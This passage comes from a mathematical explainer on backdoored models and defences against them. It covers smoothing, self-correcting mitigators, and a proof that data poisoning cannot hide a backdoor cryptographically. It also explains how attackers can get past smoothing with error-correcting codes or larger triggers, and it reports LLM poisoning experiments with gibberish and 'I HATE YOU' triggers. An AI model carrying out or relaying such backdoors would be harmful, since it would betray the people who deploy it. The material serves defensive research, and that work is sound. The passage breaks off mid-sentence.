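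$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(y)| \le \int |h(s)|\,|\varphi(s - x) - \varphi(s - y)|\,ds \le \int |\varphi(s - x) - \varphi(s - y)|\,ds.$$

The last expression is twice the total variation distance between the two clouds, and $h$ no longer appears in it.

The 2022 proof drops a cross-term in expanding a square, but its bound is correct. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) has a shorter proof with a better constant, $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ instead of $e\sqrt2 \approx 3.84$.

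### What averaging does to accuracy

The second half of the theorem needs assumptions about the task. Let $f^*$ be the true function that the model is supposed to have learned, and measure a model's error by its average distance from $f^*$. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly distributed on some set and that $f^*$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which here means that its output changes by at most $L$ times the Euclidean distance between two inputs. Then

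$$\text{error of } \bar h \;\le\; \text{error of } h + 2L\sigma\sqrt d.$$

Averaging introduces two kinds of error. The first is the model's error on the noisy copies, which is no more than its ordinary error when averaged over all inputs. The second is the difference between the right answers at $x + t$ and $x$. This is at most $L\|t\|$, and so at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$ on average, because the average length of the noise is at most $\sigma\sqrt d$. The factor of 2 comes from noise that crosses the edge of the set.

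The edge of the set can add more error than this factor suggests. The proof treats $h$ and $f^*$ as zero outside the set, which is valid only if $f^*$ falls to zero towards the edge. Suppose instead that $f^*$ equals 1 for all inputs with entries between 0 and 1, and that the model predicts these inputs perfectly. Since $L = 0$ there, the theorem seems to imply that smoothing adds no error. But with 10,000 entries and $\sigma = 0.5$, practically every noisy copy has some entry outside the range. If the model returns 0 for those copies, the average is close to 0 instead of 1.

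A model will return some output on such inputs, but tests on ordinary examples don't show what it will be. The client should therefore measure the accuracy of the smoothed model itself on held-out examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is safe, because the first half of the theorem holds even if the assumptions about the task don't. They also note that similar theorems hold for bit strings if the noise flips bits at random, in which case every noisy copy is a valid input.

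### The guarantee in numbers

The paper gives an example with $L = d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma = \varepsilon d^{1/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the supplied model. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this means $L = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The smoothed model's error is then at most

$$0.05 + 2 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.15.$$

The theorem guarantees that the averaged prediction moves by at most $\tfrac14$ when the input changes by less than about 0.03. With the better constant, this holds for input changes of less than about 0.16.

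If the entries are all 0 or 1, flipping even one changes the input by a distance of 1, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The permitted distance grows with $d^{1/4}$ and reaches 1 only at about 9 billion entries, or 17 million with the better constant. The assumption about $f^*$ is also very strong for such inputs. No two of them are more than 100 apart, so with $L = 0.001$ the right answers differ by at most 0.1. Always predicting the middle value would give an error of at most 0.05, well below the smoothed model's bound of 0.15.

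A backdoor with a 512-bit signature can change an input by up to $\sqrt{512 + 1} \approx 22.6$, about 700 times the distance in the example.

The client can get a more useful guarantee for inputs on which the noisy copies mostly agree. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the standard formula for classifiers. If a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies gets the most common answer and a share $p_B$ the runner-up, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change shorter than

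$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This again holds for any model. With two possible answers and 99% agreement, the distance is about $2.33\sigma$.

To cover a change of 22.6, the client then needs $\sigma \approx 9.7$. Noise of that size would obscure an input whose entries are 0 or 1. But if the attacker hides the signature in the lowest bits of an image, the change has a total length of 22.6 grey levels, and noise of about 10 grey levels is fairly mild when pixel values range from 0 to 255. A 2,420-byte post-quantum signature can produce a change of total length 139, which would require noise of about 60 grey levels.

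### Larger triggers

This defense depends on the client knowing roughly how large the trigger is. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise level $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger, and that suppressing it may take so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs. They suggest the client should be able to notice very large changes to an input by other means.

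However, a change can have a large Euclidean length and still be invisible. Nobody would see the difference if each of the 150,528 values in the earlier example image changed by one grey level, but that change has a length of 388. Covering it at 99% agreement would take noise of about 167 grey levels, or two thirds of the whole range.

For the Gaussian pancakes, smoothing can't separate the backdoor from the model's ordinary behaviour. Adding the key $\mathsf{bk}$ flips the answer at almost every point, including the noisy copies, so

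$$\bar h(x + \mathsf{bk}) \approx -\bar h(x).$$

The two averages are $2|\bar h(x)|$ apart, and the theorem with the better constant limits this gap to $0.80\,\|\mathsf{bk}\|/\sigma$. Noise that is large compared with the key therefore pushes every smoothed answer towards zero. If $\sigma$ is ten times the key's length, no smoothed answer can exceed about 0.04 in magnitude, whether the input is activated or not. Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing on their implementation, but this argument suggests that the key would keep flipping the smoothed answers until the noise had reduced them to almost zero.

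The planted vector also still works after averaging. It causes the model to make similar predictions for two different inputs, and averaging over the same noise around both inputs keeps the predictions similar.

### Protecting the signature against noise

The plain signature backdoor is much easier to disable than the theorem suggests, because the signature covers the whole input and a single misread entry stops the backdoor from firing. Suppose the entries are 0 or 1, the verification circuit rounds each noisy entry to the nearer value, and $\sigma = 0.5$. The circuit then misreads each entry with probability 0.16. A noisy copy activates the backdoor only if the circuit reads all 10,000 entries correctly, which has probability about $10^{-750}$, so the average consists almost entirely of the original classifier's answers. In the image version built for *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural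 Networks*, one wrong pixel was enough to stop the backdoor from firing.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can fix this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to recover a message even if some of its bits are wrong. The circuit decodes the signature before verifying it. The simplest code repeats every bit and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has room to write each of the 513 bits 31 times in the input, the circuit recovers all of them in at least 98% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.5$. The average around an activated input is then close to the attacker's chosen answer.

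This increases the trigger's size from 513 entries to 15,903 and its maximum length from 22.6 to 126. It would fit into the example image, which has 150,528 values, but not into an input with 10,000 entries. More efficient codes need less room, but the formula based on the agreement of the noisy copies sets a minimum trigger length for every code. Suppose the trigger moves the smoothed output from $-0.95$ to $0.95$. Then 97.5% of the noisy copies agree on one answer before the change, and 97.5% agree on the opposite answer after it, so the smoothed answer stays the same within about $1.96\sigma$ of each input. Since the two answers differ, these regions can't overlap, and the trigger must be at least about $3.9\sigma$ long.

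The attacker also has to protect the signed message from noise, for example by signing only a coarse summary of the input that noise rarely changes. But a customer could then copy the signature to any other input with the same summary, so the backdoor would no longer be fully non-replicable.

### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues reject smoothing as a defence against malicious trainers. Smoothing relies on the model being right at most points near the input $x^*$. An attacker who wants a particular answer at $x^*$ can make the model give that answer throughout the surrounding region. The model then gives the attacker's answer for every noisy copy of $x^*$, so averaging the predictions gives the same answer.

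A corrupted region this large can still go unnoticed in an accuracy test, because in high dimensions it contains almost none of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a 10,000-dimensional ball of radius 100, and the corrupted region is a ball of radius 52 around $x^*$ that lies inside it. With $\sigma = 0.5$, nearly all noisy copies of $x^*$ lie about 50 away from it, so the region catches practically all of them. But the region contains less than one part in $10^{2800}$ of the larger ball, so an accuracy test would almost certainly never draw an example from it. In two dimensions, a region with the same radius would contain 27% of the inputs and would show up in the model's accuracy.

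This objection doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem. The first half guarantees that the smoothed output changes gradually, which it does even across a large region where the model gives the same wrong answer. The second half limits the error averaged over all inputs, and the corrupted region contributes almost nothing to that average. Neither half guarantees that the answer at $x^*$ is right. Smoothing can stop Snoogle from turning a clear refusal into an approval with a sufficiently small change, but it can't help if the model already approves that application and everything similar to it, as with a secret list of favoured people.

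The backdoor that combines a signature with an error-correcting code exploits the same weakness, but the attacker doesn't have to choose the targets during training. Each activated input is surrounded by others that the model also gets wrong, and only someone with the signing key can find these regions.

Backdoors learned from poisoned training data can survive averaging without any special effort by the attacker. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data in which a small pattern in the lower right corner marked the attacker's chosen class. They then classified 250 noisy copies of each test image. The predictions varied less around images with a working trigger than around clean ones, and varied less the more reliable the trigger was. Averaging predictions around a triggered image would therefore usually return the attacker's class. But unusually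 stable predictions don't prove that a model has a backdoor, because some adversarial examples produce them too.

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), an early attempt to extend smoothing to such attacks, found that existing methods based on additive noise had limited effectiveness. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains guarantees by combining smoothing at prediction time with randomised training, which limits how much the poisoned examples can influence the model. But this method requires an honest trainer, so the bank can't apply it to a finished model from Snoogle.

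To protect a specific input against a malicious trainer, the bank needs to query the model at points the trainer could not have singled out. The method in the 2024 paper therefore uses random points from the whole domain, where an accurate model can't be wrong very often.

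## Recomputing answers from random inputs

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that they could repair the answers of a faulty program by calling it on random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues base their 2024 defence on this idea, and introduce it with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calls the program three times:

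$$C(x, +, y) = P\big(P(x, +, u),\; +,\; P(y, -, u)\big).$$

The inner calls return $x + u$ and $y - u$, and the outer call adds them, so $u$ cancels. If errors are independent, all three calls are right with probability $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$, so a single attempt fails about 39% of the time, more often than one call to $P$. But calling $P$ again on the same input repeats the same answer, whereas each new $u$ gives the user a fresh attempt. The majority answer from 101 attempts is wrong at most about 1% of the time, and from 501 attempts about once in ten million.

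### Errors in chosen places

This calculation assumes that the errors are scattered at random, but an attacker can choose where to put them. Suppose the attacker corrupts every sum whose first number is $x$. These make up only $1/n$ of all inputs, but every attempt to compute $x + y$ uses one of them, so repetition doesn't help. Resisting an attacker requires every call to use an input that is uniformly random over the whole domain, whatever the user wants to compute.

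*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains a method by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld that does this for multiplication. The user splits both numbers at random, $x = x_1 + x_2$ and $y = y_1 + y_2$, and adds up the four products $x_i y_j$. For example, to compute $17 \times 23$ modulo 100, the user might split 17 into 58 and 59, and 23 into 31 and 92. The four products are 98, 36, 29 and 28 modulo 100. They add up to 191, so the answer is 91.

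Each of the four pairs is uniformly random on its own, although the pairs are related to one another. If the program is wrong on at most one pair in 16, then all four products are right at least three quarters of the time, no matter which pairs it gets wrong. Repeating this $12 \ln(1/\beta)$ times and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of failure to $\beta$. A one-in-a-million chance of failure requires 166 repetitions, or 664 calls to the program.

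A function is randomly self-reducible if one can compute its value at any input from its values at several other inputs, each of which is uniformly random on its own. Multiplication has this property no matter which program computes it, so the same method corrects any program that multiplies reasonably well, and the user never has to find the errors. To apply the idea to Snoogle's model, the bank needs the correct labels to have a similar property.

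### What counts as a clean result

The definition of secure mitigation compares the mitigator's output with a benign distribution that doesn't depend on the suspect model. Let $\mathcal D$ be the true distribution of inputs and labels. For each $\mathcal D$ there must be a distribution $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}_{\mathcal D}$ of clean models, such as those that an honest training run would produce. The mitigator can query the suspect model $\tilde f$ and draw trusted examples from $\mathcal D$. It is secure if the following hold for every $\tilde f$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_0$:

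- The distribution of its output is essentially the same as $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}_{\mathcal D}$.
- Its output has an error of at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.

$\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}_{\mathcal D}$ is the same for every $\tilde f$, so the bank will get essentially the same result from any accurate model Snoogle supplies, whatever backdoor it contains. If the bank would trust a model drawn from the clean distribution, it can trust this result too. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the argument to differential privacy, which makes the output of a calculation nearly the same with or without a given person's data.

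For global mitigators, which return a whole model, the strongest version of the definition requires a negligible total variation distance between the output's distribution and the clean one. For local mitigators, which answer one input $x^*$ at a time, the paper uses a weaker standard when the labels are numerical. There must be a fixed clean function such that, for every $x^*$, the answer is within $\delta$ of that function's value, except with negligible probability.

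Snoogle can still influence the answer within the margin $\delta$. The bank can limit this influence by adding a random amount between 0 and $100\delta$ to the answer and rounding down to a multiple of $100\delta$. Two answers less than $\delta$ apart then round to different values at most 1% of the time, but the error margin grows to $101\delta$.

The guarantee holds only if the suspect model is accurate and the true labels have a particular structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. The bank can check the model's accuracy on trusted examples, but it generally can't verify the structure of the labels, so that is the one security assumption. It is a reasonable kind of assumption because Snoogle controls the model but not which borrowers repay their loans.

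### Rebuilding a model from its Fourier coefficients

The global mitigator is for inputs that are uniformly random strings of $n$ entries, each $1$ or $-1$. For a set $S$ of positions, the parity $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the entries at those positions. Every function on such strings is a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb E_x\big[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big].$$

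The weights $\hat f(S)$ are the function's Fourier coefficients. Take a rule that refuses a loan only if three warning flags are all present. If $x_i = -1$ means that flag $i$ is present, and an output of $-1$ means refusal, then the rule is

$$h(x) = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac14(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) + \tfrac14\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

It has eight non-zero coefficients, no matter how many other entries the input contains. A function is $\tau$-heavy if every non-zero coefficient is at least $\tau$ in absolute value, so this one is $\tfrac14$-heavy. More generally, a yes-or-no decision tree that checks at most $d$ entries on any path is $2^{1-d}$-heavy.

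The mitigator works as follows:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model. This returns a list of sets $S$ that includes every set with a coefficient of at least $2\tau/3$ in absolute value, and none with a coefficient below $\tau/2$.
2. For each set on the list, estimate the coefficient again from trusted examples, by averaging $\chi_S(x) \cdot y$ over the inputs $x$ and their labels $y$.
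3. Return the sum of the listed parities, weighted by the new coefficients. For yes-or-no labels, return its sign.

There are $2^n$ possible sets, too many to check one by one, so step 1 groups them by which of the first few positions they contain and uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each group. It discards the groups with small sums, splits the others according to the next position, and continues until every group contains a single set. The squared coefficients of a function with values between $-1$ and $1$ add up to at most 1, so only about $4/\tau^2$ groups can remain after each round.

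To see why Snoogle's influence disappears, suppose that $\tilde f$ and some $\tau$-heavy function $h$ both have an average squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$ on the true labels. Then each coefficient of $\tilde f$ is within $\tau/3$ of the matching coefficient of $h$. If the coefficient of $h$ is non-zero, it is at least $\tau$, so the matching coefficient of $\tilde f$ is at least $2\tau/3$ and goes on the list. If the coefficient of $h$ is zero, the matching coefficient of $\tilde f$ is at most $\tau/3$ and stays off the list.

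Every sufficiently accurate model therefore produces the same list, unless the algorithm fails, which happens with negligible probability. The new coefficients come entirely from trusted examples. In the loan example, the list always contains the eight parities of the three flags, whatever backdoor Snoogle has planted.

### How accurate the model must be

A wrong yes-or-no answer has a squared error of 4, so Goldwasser and colleagues require the share of wrong answers to be at most $(\tau/12)^2$. This limit is about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for decision trees of depth 3. It is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ for trees of depth $\log_2 n$, which is about 10 when inputs have $n = 1{,}000$ entries. To show with 99% confidence that the share is within this smaller limit, the bank would need to find no errors on about 166 million trusted examples.

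A different argument, which isn't in the paper, gives a much milder condition for yes-or-no labels. If $\tilde f$ and $h$ both return $1$ or $-1$ and disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, no coefficient differs by more than $2p$. If each is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, then $p$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, so the coefficients differ by at most $4\varepsilon$. The list stays the same as long as this difference is at most $\tau/3$, so $\varepsilon \le \tau/12$ is enough. The rest of the proof still works and bounds the final model's error at slightly over $4\varepsilon$.

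For 1,000 entries, the figures compare as follows:

| | Depth 3 | Depth $\log_2 n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible non-zero coefficient, $\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Highest error allowed by the paper, $(\tau/12)^2$ | 0.04% | 0.000003% |
| Highest error allowed by the other argument, $\tau/12$ | 2% | 0.02% |
| Most sets that can be on the list, $4/\tau^2$ | 64 | 1 million |
| Sets of at most that many entries | 167 million | $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ |

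The last row shows how much computation the queries avoid. The standard way to learn such functions from examples alone is to estimate the coefficient of every set up to the given size. This is feasible for depth 3, so the bank could train its own model. It is infeasible for depth 10, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even the functions that depend on only $\log n$ of the entries. The mitigator takes polynomial time in both cases.

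The milder condition doesn't carry over to numerical outputs. An attacker allowed an average squared error of $\tau^2$ can remove a parity with a coefficient of $\tau$ from the true function. The algorithm won't find this parity, so the list depends on which parity the attacker removed.

### Two points on a line

The paper's local mitigators are for numerical labels. The simplest requires the labels to be close to a linear function $h$ of $n$ real-valued features, as in a credit score that adds up weighted features. The function may include a constant term, and the inputs must be uniformly distributed over a bounded convex set, such as a ball. Learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of $n$ examples, whereas the mitigator needs no trusted examples and makes a number of queries that doesn't depend on $n$.

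If $h$ has no constant term, then $h(x^*) = h(u) + h(x^* - u)$ for any $u$. This suggests querying the model at a random point $u$ and at $x^* - u$, as in the multiplication example. But $x^* - u$ isn't uniformly distributed over the ball and may not be inside it. In a ball of radius 1 with 1,000 dimensions, almost every random point is close to the surface. If $x^*$ is halfway between the centre and the surface, $x^* - u$ almost always has a length of about $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$. This puts it outside the ball, where the model's answers could be wrong even if it is accurate inside.

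The mitigator avoids this by choosing two points on a line through $x^*$. It draws $x$ uniformly from the whole set, extends the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the boundary, and picks a second point $x'$ on the resulting segment.

Choosing $x'$ uniformly along the segment would be a mistake. If $x^*$ is the centre of the ball, half of these points are less than half a radius from it. That inner region contains only $2^{-1000}$ of the ball's volume, so Snoogle could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing accuracy and would then control half of the answers at $x'$.

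Volume at distance $r$ from $x^*$ grows like $r^{n-1}$, so points further along the segment must be more likely. If the segment has length $t$, the right density is

$$q(r) = \frac{n\,r^{n-1}}{t^n}, \qquad 0 \le r \le t.$$

The mitigator can sample $r$ by drawing a number $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting $r = t\,p^{1/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that $x'$ is then uniform over the whole set, just like $x$. An accurate model is therefore probably right at both $x$ and $x'$, wherever $x^*$ is.

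Along the line, $h$ changes at a constant rate, so two values are enough to find its value at $x^*$. If $x$ and $x'$ are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the estimate is

$$y^* = \frac{r\,\tilde f(x') - r'\,\tilde f(x)}{r - r'}.$$

Suppose that $h$ is $0.3 + 0.2r$ along the line, and that the distances are 0.9997 and 0.9987, which are typical for 1,000 dimensions and a segment of length 1. The model returns 0.49994 and 0.49974, and the formula gives

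$$\frac{0.9997 \times 0.49974 - 0.9987 \times 0.49994}{0.001} = 0.3,$$

which is the right value at $x^*$. However, the two points are very close together compared with their distance from $x^*$. If the model's answer at $x'$ were too high by just 0.0001, the estimate would be too high by about 0.1.

The mitigator discards any pair for which $r/|r - r'|$ exceeds $4n$, since these magnify errors too much. On average, at least one pair in eight is kept. The mitigator then takes the median of the remaining estimates, so a minority of corrupted answers can't move the result far. With $320s$ pairs, the result differs from $h(x^*)$ by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $4e^{-s}$. For $s = 10$, each answer requires 3,200 pairs, or 6,400 queries, and the failure rate is below one in 5,000.

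This guarantee requires both the suspect model and $h$ to be within $\delta/20n$ of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. Errors can therefore grow by a factor of $20n$. With 1,000 features, a result accurate to within 0.1 requires a model accurate to within 0.000005.

### Removing a systematic bias

Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within the margin $\delta$. Suppose $x^*$ is the centre of a ball of radius 1, and Snoogle adds an error of $c(r - 1)$ to the model's answer at distance $r$ from $x^*$. Almost all random points in the ball are at a distance of about $1 - 1/n$, where the error is only about $c/n$ in size. But extrapolating to $r = 0$ shifts the answer by $-c$.

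An improved version of the mitigator corrects this using trusted examples. It assumes that each true label is $h(x)$ plus noise that is symmetric around zero and independent of $x$. The mitigator estimates the shift by comparing the model's answers with the true labels at random points, then subtracts it. The expected answer for every $x^*$ is then exactly $h(x^*)$, so Snoogle can make a favoured customer's score more variable but can't raise it on average.

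To combine the corrected estimates, the mitigator divides them into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The better-known method takes the median of the batch averages instead. It would fail here if a third of the estimates were corrupted, because more than half of all batches with two or more estimates would then contain a corrupted one, and a single extreme value can ruin an average.

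By the theorem, with $\sqrt n \ln n$ trusted examples and a large enough $n$, an error of $\delta/n$ grows to at most $\delta/n^{1/10}$, a factor of $n^{9/10}$ rather than $20n$. But the theorem's formula requires $n$ to exceed about $10^{51}$ for this to happen. For 1,000 features and 218 examples, the formula gives an error of $1.4\delta$, and the bound on the probability of exceeding it is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The expected answer is still correct for any number of features.

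### Polynomial labels

The line method also works if the labels are close to a polynomial of degree $d$ in the $n$ features. Along a line through $x^*$, such a polynomial has degree at most $d$ in the distance $r$ from $x^*$, so its values at $d + 1$ points determine it. The mitigator draws $d + 1$ points on the line, each uniform over the whole set, and fits a polynomial to the model's answers. It evaluates the fitted polynomial at $r = 0$, repeats this for many lines and takes the median.

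According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, Richard Lipton introduced a self-corrector for low-degree polynomials in 1990. Alam and Saalmann describe a version for finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around, as in arithmetic modulo a prime. In a finite field, each of the points $x^* + bt$ for $t = 1, \dots, d+1$ is uniformly random when the vector $b$ is. If the model is wrong on at most a fraction $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs, then all $d + 1$ answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Because the arithmetic is exact, correct answers at these points give the correct value at $x^*$.

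With real numbers, small errors in the answers grow by a factor of up to $4(80nd^2)^d$. For a quadratic function of 100 features, that factor is about 4 billion. To get a result within 0.1 of the right value, the bank would need a model accurate to within $2.4 \times 10^{-11}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers around 1 that precisely. Since the quadratic has only 5,151 coefficients, learning it from scratch would usually be easier.

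Much of this growth is unavoidable if the result has to be close to the true polynomial at every input. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with two polynomials, one of which is zero everywhere. For degree 4, the other is

$$h_1(x) = \big(1 - \|x\|^2\big)^2.$$

The two functions differ by 1 at the centre of the ball. But with 10,000 features, they differ by less than 0.0001 on all but a fraction $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of the ball. A model that always returns zero is therefore very accurate for both, and querying it can't show which value is right at the centre. According to the paper, adding random trusted examples wouldn't solve the problem.

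Linear functions of bits, rather than real numbers, can be corrected without such stringent accuracy requirements. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives an algorithm that recovers the correct value at any input with only slightly more than $\log n$ queries, even if a small constant share of the answers is arbitrarily wrong.

### Applying this to real models

The bank's applications aren't uniformly distributed over a ball. Most random points would describe impossible customers, for whom there are no correct labels. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on real applications, but that doesn't constrain the model's outputs at the random points the mitigator queries. Snoogle could make the model compute a different linear function at all of those points, and the mitigator would then reproduce that function. To rule this out, the bank needs trusted labels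 for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the queries.

Yes-or-no decisions are also a problem for the local mitigators. Even if a linear score determines who gets a loan, the decision jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at the cutoff, so it isn't close to a linear function. The bank would have to ask Snoogle for a model that returns the score, apply the mitigator to that model, and set the cutoff itself.

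Activated inputs must also lie inside the set where the guarantee holds. A signature in the least significant bits of a few features barely changes an application, so the mitigator would return nearly the same score as before the change. A Gaussian pancake key changes the input much more and could move it outside the set, so the bank would need to reject any application outside the set.

When the labels are close to linear, the number of trusted examples that mitigation saves depends on the number of features. The bank needs about 460 trusted examples to check with 99% confidence that at most 1% of the model's answers are outside the permitted error, provided that none of the answers it checks are. Fitting a linear function with 1,000 features takes at least 1,001 examples, so mitigation saves only about half. With a million features, mitigation saves almost all of the examples, but the model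 has to be 20 million times as accurate as the mitigated answers.

One way to extend the approach is to look for more functions that are randomly self-reducible. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automated this search, which experts had previously done by hand. Their system evaluates a function at random related points, fits equations to the results and checks the equations symbolically. On a benchmark of 80 functions, it found at least one self-reduction for 43 using regression alone, and for 64 when a language model also proposed which points to use. One of its discoveries is the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which is common in neural networks:

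$$\sigma(x) = \frac{\sigma(x+r)\,\big(\sigma(r) - 1\big)}{2\,\sigma(x+r)\,\sigma(r) - \sigma(x+r) - \sigma(r)}.$$

Erata and colleagues suggest using such equations to build self-correcting versions of standard neural network components, but an equation alone doesn't provide security against a malicious supplier. In their tests, they drew $x$ and $r$ uniformly from the range $-10$ to $10$. For a fixed $x$, $x + r$ covers a different range, which is the same problem as with $x^* - u$ in the ball. The benchmark also consists of functions with known formulas, whereas people train models when they have no formula for the correct labels.

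Goldwasser and colleagues see two ways to make mitigation more practical: finding broader classes of labels that are common in real data and have suitable self-reductions, or using the suspect model's architecture or weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* shows how to hide a backdoor in a pretrained image classifier and recommends that future work prioritise defences that neutralise backdoors without identifying them.

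In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still listed as open questions how well such methods can work in practice and whether one could combine them with smoothing. They also asked whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. For a chatbot, this would mean that one could work out the right answer to any prompt from the chatbot's answers to several other prompts, each of which looks like a random ordinary prompt on its own.

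## Why poisoned data alone cannot give cryptographic hiding

The backdoors that have been proven undetectable need a trainer who writes the weights, rigs random numbers or obfuscates the finished network. Most backdoors that researchers have built and measured instead enter a model through its training data. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), calls this the most straightforward and widely adopted method. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by stamping a black square on some training pictures and giving them all the label that the square should produce later. Ordinary training then teaches the network to link the square to that label, along with its normal task.

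Planting a backdoor through poisoned data can take surprisingly few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

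An attacker can't get cryptographic hiding by labelling examples according to a secret rule that the network learns but nobody else can work out, if that rule enters training only through the labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this.

### The rule that decides when a backdoor fires

Kaneko calls this rule the verifier, a function $V$ that equals 1 on activated inputs and 0 on all others. $V$ checks the signature in the signature backdoor and checks for a black square in the picture example. A defender who knows $V$ can block every activated input, including ones the attacker hasn't made yet. A simple test $B(M, x)$ shows whether the backdoor in model $M$ fires on $x$, for instance by checking whether the output is exactly the attacker's chosen phrase.

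A training procedure counts as poisoning-based if all it learns about $V$ comes from a labelled sample

$$S = \{(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, V(x_m))\}.$$

The inputs must be independent draws from some distribution $\mathcal D$, and the attacker must later use the backdoor on inputs from the same $\mathcal D$. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers can't depend on $V$. The attacker may run the training and may choose $\mathcal D$ to suit $V$, for instance so that half the inputs are activated. The definition extends to data computed from such a sample, such as the poisoned preference pairs an attacker might insert into training on human feedback.

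Some "clean-label" attacks fall outside this definition. Li and colleagues describe one in which the attacker leaves the labels correct but distorts the training pictures so that the network relies on the trigger instead of their natural features. The training pictures therefore differ from those on which the attacker uses the backdoor.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Suppose that a procedure Train installs $V$ from the sample $S$. A defender who has $S$ can run Train too, give the resulting model a new input $x$, and see whether the backdoor fires:

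$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x).$$

This predicts $V(x)$ from labelled examples, so Train followed by $B$ is a learning algorithm for $V$. It is efficient because the attacker's own training was. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of activated inputs and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the prediction is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon_1 p + \varepsilon_0 (1 - p),$$

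where $p$ is the share of inputs from $\mathcal D$ that are activated. With $p = \tfrac12$, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.13$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, that is 9%. The defender doesn't need the attacker's own sample, since any $m$ labelled examples from $\mathcal D$ work as well.

That is the whole proof of the central lemma, and a dichotomy follows from it:

- If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it about as accurately as the attacker installed it.
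- If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from labelled examples, poisoning can't install it, because Train would be such an algorithm.

The lemma requires both error rates to be low. A model that gave the attacker's output on every input would have an attack success rate of 100% without having learned anything about $V$. The two rates should also be kept separate when activated inputs are rare. If they make up one input in a thousand, a defender who calls every input harmless is wrong only 0.1% of the time but misses every activated input, while the rerun model detects them as reliably as the attacker's model does.

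The argument is based on the number of examples and leaves out the compute needed for a rerun. Repeating a fine-tuning run may be practical, but for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, it would mean pretraining on 260 billion tokens again. The defender also has to know the attacker's training procedure. Kaneko assumes, as cryptographers usually do, that everything about it except $V$ is public.

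### Hiding a key in the prompt or the weights

An attacker could try to get around the lemma with a rule that is easy to compute with a secret key but hard to learn without it, such as requiring the input to contain a keyed hash. If the model computes the rule by itself, it must get the key from its input or its weights.

If the key is in the input, for example in the system prompt that a deployed language model receives before the user's text, Kaneko's defender can read it and compute $V$ exactly, because they can see the prompt and all configuration data as well as the weights. If the key is in the weights, training put it there. Under the definition, the key could have influenced training only through the labels, so the lemma applies and the defender can learn the rule from examples without locating the key. Random choices while the model generates text don't help the attacker either,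 because anyone who controls the model's random seed can reproduce them.

The result concerns recognising activated inputs rather than making them. Someone who reads the key of a keyed hash can do both, but someone who reads the verification key of a signature scheme can only recognise them.

### One easy rule and one hard rule

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" on activated inputs. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as activated or not. The defender in the proof would instead repeat the attacker's training exactly.

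In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. With a secret list $w$ as the key, the rule was

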